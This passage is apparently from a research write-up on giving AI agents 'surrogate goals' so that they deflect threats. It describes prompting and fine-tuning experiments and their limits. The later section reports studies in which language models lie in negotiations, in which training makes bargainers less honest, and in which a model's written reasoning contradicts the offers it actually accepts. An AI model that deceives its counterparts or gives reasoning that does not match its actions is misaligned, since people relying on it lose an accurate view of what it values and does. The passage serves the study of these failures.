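But this inference is only as reliable as the threatener's information. When Bob wrongly believed that Alice valued her boat most, his mistake saved her 80 because she knew he was wrong and refused to pay. An agent acting for her might have concluded from his threat that she did value the boat most, and paid 100 to save it. The agent would need to know her real values to benefit from Bob's mistake.

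Pointless threats, which do the user no harm, also provide a check on the main results. A model that gave in to every threat would treat surrogate and ordinary threats alike without having adopted any particular goal. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats. They also had to explain that "burning money" meant setting fire to banknotes, because some models interpreted it as wasting money and so gave in to pointless threats.

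When used with these instructions, fine-tuning and the three-step method generally didn't make the models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The prompt's effect varied by model.

### What the experiment left out

The experiment tested whether an agent responds to threats as a surrogate goal requires. It didn't test whether a threatener would believe the agent had the goal, or whether one who believed it would threaten money rather than the user, because the scenarios already specified the threat. It therefore left out doubts like those of Bob, who threatened Alice's life unless he was at least 11/12 sure that she had the surrogate goal.

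The researchers also made the surrogate threat as costly to the threatener as the ordinary one. In practice, without information about what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours, David's agent can't determine how much burned money should count as an equivalent threat.

An agent may also give too much weight to threats from people who couldn't otherwise harm its user. The prompt tells the agent to treat a threat to burn $10,000 like a threat to spend $10,000 on harming the user. But the threatener may not know how to do $10,000 worth of harm. If the agent doesn't consider this, the surrogate goal lets the threatener make a threat that wasn't possible before.

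The agent's choices were also simple, since it could only give in or refuse. A business facing an advertising campaign against it might refuse and run advertisements of its own, but it has no obvious equivalent response when the threatener is only going to burn his money. The same difficulty arises when the original threat would draw in a third party who doesn't care about burned money. For such cases, the researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This would require active threateners, who could look for weaknesses that a fixed list of scenarios might miss.

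The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Later models may well be better at detecting and translating threats. But they may also identify a surrogate threat as harmless more quickly, which would make separate contexts more important.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, based on informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. The three-step method requires little of this reasoning, since the model only has to classify a text, rewrite it and answer. But an agent free to make its own commitments might rule out a surrogate goal by mistake. The Center plans to test whether models recommend such commitments, and whether they suggest safe Pareto improvements when these would clearly help. It intends to start with conversations, then move to negotiations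 between agents that delegate to other agents.

### Language models that misstate their preferences

Experiments on bargaining show that language models also mislead each other. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied models that each had private information and bargained by exchanging messages. Training a model to get better deals for itself made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, both bargained aggressively instead of settling on a cooperative compromise. The result favoured the seller, and the pair's combined gain was smaller than without training.

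This kind of training could undermine a surrogate goal. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its agent to have a surrogate goal and later trains it with rewards for how much money it keeps. Paying to stop a threatener from burning his own money gains the firm nothing, so the later training would probably teach the agent to refuse. Threateners who hadn't noticed the change would still expect it to pay. The firm might therefore turn a real modification into a pretence without meaning to deceive anyone.

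*PieArena* (2026) compared how often language models lied in negotiations. Other language models judged whether each statement was a lie without knowing which model had made it, and the researchers checked these judgements against people's. The rates varied widely. A one-unit increase in the gap between a model's lie rate and its opponent's was associated with an average increase of 3.23 percentage points in the model's share of what they were dividing (p = 0.001). If the rates run from 0 to 1, a one-unit gap is the gap between a model that always lies and one that never does, so the advantage is modest. The models that lied more may also have been better negotiators in other ways.

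An agent's written reasoning may not match its decisions, so a threatener who reads it may not learn the agent's real values. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports 11 cases in which a model's written explanation recommended rejecting an offer that the model accepted. It also gives an example of a false claim about costs in a negotiation between GPT-5.1 as the buyer and Claude Sonnet 5 as the seller. Repeated tests of what an agent does would therefore be better evidence about a surrogate goal than the agent's explanations, provided the agent behaves the same way when the threat is real.

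A threatener who understands a target's values may still not use that knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what the other side in a negotiation wanted. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often responded to what the other side valued without asking for something they wanted in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued the items under negotiation.

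Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. If a language model made threats in the same way, its demands would depend less on what it believed about the target's values, so she might gain less by misrepresenting them than the theory predicts. A real surrogate goal might fail for the same reason. The model could correctly conclude that David's agent minded burned money as much as rumours, and still threaten to spread the rumours.
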